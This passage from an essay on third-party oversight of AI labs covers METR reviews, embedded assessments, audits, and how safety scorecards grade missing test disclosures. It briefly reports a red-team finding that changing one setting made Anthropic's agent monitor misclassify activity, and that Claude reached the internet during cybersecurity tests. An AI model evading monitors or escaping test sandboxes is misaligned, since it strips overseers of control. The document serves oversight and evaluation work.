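Reviews can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the model's sabotage risk report on March 12, after reading an unredacted version. Late reviews can still improve the public record. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

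### When the verdict is public and the evidence isn't

METR got much deeper access for two documents it published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set.

METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended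 on that material, so readers at least know that they can't check the conclusions themselves.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

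A system card could mislead in the same way. A lab might write that a model "did not reach" its biological weapons threshold when the model had scored just below it and the testers disagreed about the result. An evaluator who saw the private results could warn the public that the card overstated how clear the result was, even if the lab kept the score secret.

Redactions sometimes matter less than this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

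### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples and proposes how to make such assessments routine.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to monitor that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with only API access would have had almost no chance of finding it.

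In the other example, METR and a second nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled the data and request more transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

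Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring, security controls on internal agents, and model alignment. The same access would also work for checking pre-release testing. An evaluator could open the log of a biology test, see when it ran and on which model files, and ask the person who ran it where the results went. If that person says the results went to the executive who approved the launch, the evaluator can look for the message and its date.

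Even a lab may not know about all of its own test records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and reported three incidents in July. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

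The fourth incident also shows that cybersecurity testing of Claude Opus 4.6 had begun before the model's February release, since it took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of the model. An evaluator can confirm this from a dated transcript without relying on a launch post. But because Anthropic's first search missed a whole set, an evaluator who finds no record of a test shouldn't immediately conclude that it never took place.

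The timing of an assessment matters too. Charnock and colleagues list visits arranged by the developer, regular visits, visits after particular events and unannounced visits, but they recommend a continuous presence. An evaluator who is there during pre-release tests doesn't have to reconstruct them afterwards, and it would be harder for the lab to create or backdate records.

Labs may hesitate to give evaluators access because evaluators might overhear trade secrets or find something embarrassing, and a court could demand their notes. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned labs to these risks while labs that refuse to take part avoid them. They suggest limiting what evaluators can take off the premises and making them wait before joining a competitor,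 as some American bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It said it was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

### Full audits

An auditor checks whether a company's practice matches its own claims or an outside standard. To audit a lab against its safety framework, the auditor would list every test the lab promised to run, then look for a record of each one. An embedded evaluator could do the same, but might instead spend the whole visit on a single monitoring system.

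In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who criticized OpenAI's handling of o3-pro, and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is an audit of an AI system within a fixed period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

If a lab is honest and keeps good records, a low level of assurance should be enough to confirm that it tested a model. The auditor would need the test logs, the model's version history and the record of the release decision. The higher levels matter when a lab might forge a log or run its tests on a different model from the one it sells. They would also protect better against a lab that shows the auditor only its best-documented release.

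Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge whether the investigators did a good job.

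This is a strong objection to an audit that ends with the verdict "safe", but a much weaker one to an audit of whether testing took place. An auditor can check a claim as precise as "We ran this virology test on the final version before June 1", even if experts disagree about what the score means.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

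Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own equity in the company they assess. Friendships are harder to exclude, partly because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other.

METR's published work suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does. It rejected the reasoning of the February report and sharply criticized the August one. But these reviews can't show how METR would handle a finding that might lead Anthropic to withdraw METR's access, and Gyges is right that Anthropic could do so. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal powers.

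Social ties are a smaller problem when METR is confirming that testing happened than when it is judging whether the testing was good enough. An evaluator with friends at a lab might judge a borderline risk too kindly without noticing. But falsely stating that a test took place on May 12 would take a deliberate lie, which the lab's own records could expose.

Labs can also control what evaluators and auditors publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even so, when a lab has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the lab allows and may never learn that others existed. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes, which could also hide a bad result.

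They set out four options for what the public might learn about an assessment:

- nothing
- a statement that it took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The lab could redact sensitive details, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

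### The smallest useful confirmation

A detailed report would be best for judging the quality of a lab's tests. Settling whether a test took place requires much less, and a lab could allow it without revealing a single score. An evaluator would sign and date a statement, and publish it by release day, with three pieces of information:

- the model's name and a digital fingerprint of the tested version, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them
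- the risk that each test covered, and the dates on which it started and finished
- how the evaluator knows, for example from running the test, watching it, reading the raw logs or taking the lab's word

The statement would be weak evidence if the evaluator had only taken the lab's word, but very strong evidence if the evaluator had inspected the logs and compared the tested model's fingerprint with the released model's. The statement could also give the date when the results reached the person who approved the release.

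In the earlier invented example with voluntary publishing, a lab released 350 models without a report and had tested 160 of them. Suppose evaluators issue such statements for 80 of the tested models and wrongly for two of the 190 untested ones. The chance that the lab tested a model then rises from 46% to about 98% if the model has a statement, and falls to about 30% if it doesn't.

Before the tests begin, the lab and the evaluator should agree to publish the statement, so that the lab can't cancel it after seeing a bad result. People who compile scorecards could then ask labs for it. The Future of Life Institute already sends companies a survey that asks about external testing, but a signed statement would be better evidence than a company's own answer.

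A lab with no outside evaluator could still prepare for later accusations that it tested only after release. On the day it finishes a test, it could publish a fingerprint of the results file without publishing the file. If accused, it could show the file privately to someone its critics trust, who would recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A match would prove that the file existed when the fingerprint was published, though not that its contents were true.

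METR's June summary for Mythos 5 includes the model's name, the kind of access METR had and the number of tasks. If it had also included the test dates and a fingerprint of the model from Anthropic, it would have confirmed when METR tested the model and which version METR used.

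## Should a scorecard count missing information as a failure?

Few labs publish dated, signed statements about their tests, so scorecard compilers often have to decide what to enter when they find no information. Counting missing information as a failure is fair if the score measures what the public can check, but "unknown" is the accurate entry if the score is meant to show whether a company tested its models.

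Whether a scorecard counts missing information as a failure can change a company's published grade. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, and each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. One domain, Risk Assessment, covers testing. The institute looked for dangerous capability evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 model and entered "Not Mentioned" under every risk. The experts gave DeepSeek an F in Risk Assessment, and the company's overall score was 0.47, also an F.

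The institute let its experts decide how much each item should count, and they seem to have treated missing information in different ways. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

### The case for failing blanks

A developer knows what it tested and can usually share that information easily. The Future of Life Institute emailed a survey to all nine companies on April 20, 2026, with six questions about external testing before release, and collected evidence until June 3. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. When a company has had six weeks to answer a direct question, the missing answer is partly its own choice.

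Companies can reply that they have no obligation to answer a private nonprofit's survey, especially when the nonprofit has its own policy goals. The institute scores companies on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe. It also scores survey participation under Information Sharing, another of the six domains, so a company that doesn't answer can lose points there and again in Risk Assessment. These are decent reasons to ignore the survey, but they don't explain why a company wouldn't publish the same facts on its own website.

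Supporters of counting missing information as a failure also argue that secret testing gives the public no assurance. Opponents can accept this and answer that the score should then be called something like "public assurance" instead of "risk assessment". Medical research offers some support for treating missing information as a warning. *Assessment of the Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of heart disease trials, notes that trials with inadequate or unclear allocation concealment found larger treatment effects than trials that reported adequate concealment. But this finding combines the inadequate and unclear trials, and the inadequate ones may account for much of the difference.

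The third argument is that ignoring missing information rewards companies for withholding it. Suppose the institute left out any domain for which it had no information. Anthropic's worst grade was a D+ in Existential Safety. If Anthropic had disclosed nothing in that domain, its overall score would have been the average of the other five, between 2.85 and 2.93, and its overall grade would have risen from C+ to B-.

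Counting missing information as a failure avoids this problem, but it gives the weakest companies little reason to publish, since a company whose results would earn an F gets the same grade by hiding them. xAI published test results, which one expert said had "gaping holes", and got a D- in Risk Assessment. That grade was one step above those of the four companies that offered little or nothing to assess, and the extra step added less than 0.17 points to xAI's overall score.

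### The case against

A scorecard that counts missing information as a failure can present an unreported test as one that was never run. The Future of Life Institute writes that "no company conducts human uplift trials" for the models it graded. It had fairly good grounds for saying this about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, because Anthropic had listed the kinds of evaluation it used and did not include uplift trials. But the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is only "Not Mentioned", which leaves open whether OpenAI ran any.

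The Danish medical trials give a rough idea of how often such an assumption would be wrong. Failing every trial with an unclear paper would have been a mistake at least 40% of the time, and possibly almost always, by the looser criteria in Pildal, Chan and colleagues' *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005).

Defenders can say that a zero means only that there is no public evidence, and the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. But this caveat is in a report of more than 100 pages, and most people see only the letter grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had all received failing grades. The reasons were quite different. The panel criticized xAI over reports that its product had generated sexual images of children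 on a large scale, while for DeepSeek it had little to assess in several domains.

Counting missing information as a failure also favors companies that are good at paperwork. Stelling and colleagues answer that they chose criteria for SaferAI's ratings that companies ought to document publicly. They add that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but that safety frameworks are supposed to create that kind of accountability. This is a good answer for a rating of written promises, but it works less well for the institute's Risk Assessment domain, which covers the tests a company has carried out. A lab with excellent tests and poor documents should score well in that domain, but it can't when missing information counts as a failure.

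Some companies report to officials instead of the public. Mistral could have sent the European Commission's AI Office a detailed account of its testing and still received an F. The institute tried to reduce this bias for Chinese companies by giving its experts a summary of Chinese rules. It suggests that these companies make few public commitments partly because their regulators expect something else. That doesn't excuse DeepSeek's missing biology tests, since China's required filings don't cover them.

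The objection I find hardest to answer is that a zero hides what a company needs to do next.

Z.ai and DeepSeek both got an F in Risk Assessment. But the institute recorded that Z.ai had run a final round of safety evaluations on the version of GLM-5 it released, without giving details, and it recorded no such evaluations for DeepSeek. Z.ai may only need to publish its results, while DeepSeek may first need to run the tests. Yet the institute gave both companies the same three recommendations, word for word: publish a safety framework, do more safety research and set up a whistleblower policy. Defenders of the grading can fairly reply that either company could clear this up with a short statement.

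### Recalculating DeepSeek's grade

The Future of Life Institute uses American grade points, in which a C+ is worth 2.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. A score must reach a letter's full value to earn it. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the grade table, although it is given as a C+ in one sentence of the report. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a score of 1.23 earned a D, although it was closer to a D+ (1.3). If the domains use the same cutoffs, DeepSeek's F in Risk Assessment could mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

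Now suppose, purely hypothetically, that DeepSeek had tested V4 in private and that its work deserved a C+, the highest grade any company got in this domain. The overall score is an average of six domains, so it would rise by

- (2.3 − 0.7) / 6 ≈ 0.27 if the F stood for almost 0.7
- (2.3 − 0) / 6 ≈ 0.38 if the F stood for 0

DeepSeek's score would then be between 0.74 and 0.85, which is a D-. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists only whole letter grades, with a D at 1.0, so on that scale DeepSeek would still get an F.

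A C+ is a generous assumption. Half of the domain's six items concern outsiders, including bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), which a company can hardly run in secret. Three other companies also got an F in Risk Assessment, and they deserve the same benefit of the doubt:

| Company | Published score | Risk Assessment left out | Risk Assessment raised to C+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.92–1.06 (D- or D) | 1.15–1.26 (D) |
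| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.90–1.04 (D- or D) | 1.14–1.25 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.42–0.56 (F) | 0.74–0.85 (D-) |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.26–0.40 (F) | 0.60–0.71 (F or D-) |

So the missing information could easily change a letter grade, but if all four companies had tested equally well in secret, DeepSeek would still trail Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Four ways to score a blank

Scoring missing information as zero is simple and keeps companies from gaining by hiding bad results. But readers then can't tell whether a company failed or didn't report anything.

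Leaving the blank out of a company's score has the same effect as assuming the company would have scored its own average in the missing domain. The resulting score is too high for a company with something to hide and too low for one whose testing is better than the rest of its record.

A separate "unknown" mark is more honest. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, introduced a tool in 2008 that let reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. *RoB 2*, the paper that presented the tool's replacement, reports that "unclear" ratings were common. For example, *A descriptive analysis of a representative sample of pediatric randomized controlled trials* rated 227 of 300 trials unclear on allocation concealment. An AI scorecard with that many unknowns would put little pressure on companies.

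The newer tool, described in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), lets reviewers answer "No information" only if the circumstances don't support a reasonable guess. If an experienced team ran a large trial for regulators, reviewers can answer "Probably yes" on concealment even when the paper doesn't mention it. The effect of a "No information" answer depends on the question. If researchers would normally report the item, its absence raises concern. If the question is about signs of a problem, the answer means there is no evidence of one.

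The same approach would suit AI companies. Missing biology results for a large new model would raise concern, while a lack of reports about retaliation would not count against a company.

Reviewers can also ask for missing information. *Medical treatment of eosinophilic esophagitis*, a Cochrane review, sought data and clarification from the researchers behind 35 studies, and all but 11 replied. *Tai Chi for Stroke Rehabilitation* treated a refusal to answer as a high risk of bias, but recorded "unclear" if there was no answer after at least five phone calls or two emails. A scorecard could separate companies that refused from those that never replied and those that nobody asked. It could also borrow wording from *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise*, a review that says a missing description "does not in itself confirm that concealment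 was inadequate".

The fourth option is to report a range from the worst case to the best. Statisticians do something similar when they recalculate a result under different assumptions about missing data. With C+ as the best case, DeepSeek's grade would run from F to D-. A wide range shows readers that a ranking depends on what companies haven't disclosed, but somebody has to choose the best case, and overlapping ranges are hard to rank.

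Readers tend to want a single number. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers on AI Lab Watch and described the site as mostly a collection of information. A commenter defended the numbers as "much better than nothing". A scorecard can print a single score with the range next to it.

### Which rule suits whom

A customer, such as a hospital choosing between two chatbots, should usually ask the suppliers about the risks it cares about, then count any information still missing as a failure. If it wrongly rejects a well-tested product, it loses little because it can buy the other one. The overall grade is less useful to a hospital because it mixes testing with matters such as whistleblower policies.

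A regulator with the power to demand records should first mark missing information "unknown" and set a deadline for the company to supply it. If the company produces good unpublished tests, the regulator can tell it to publish them. If the company has none, the regulator can tell it to run some, where the law allows. Scoring each company as a range, from worst case to best, helps a regulator with few staff decide whom to ask first, because the regulator can skip companies it would treat the same way at both ends.

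Campaigners who want companies to publish more can reasonably score missing information as zero, as long as they call the result a disclosure score. They need other evidence to accuse a company of skipping tests. They can also criticize DeepSeek's record without claiming to know whether it tested V4, because even if it had done secret testing that deserved an A+ (4.3), its overall score would have been between 1.07 and 1.19, which is only a D.
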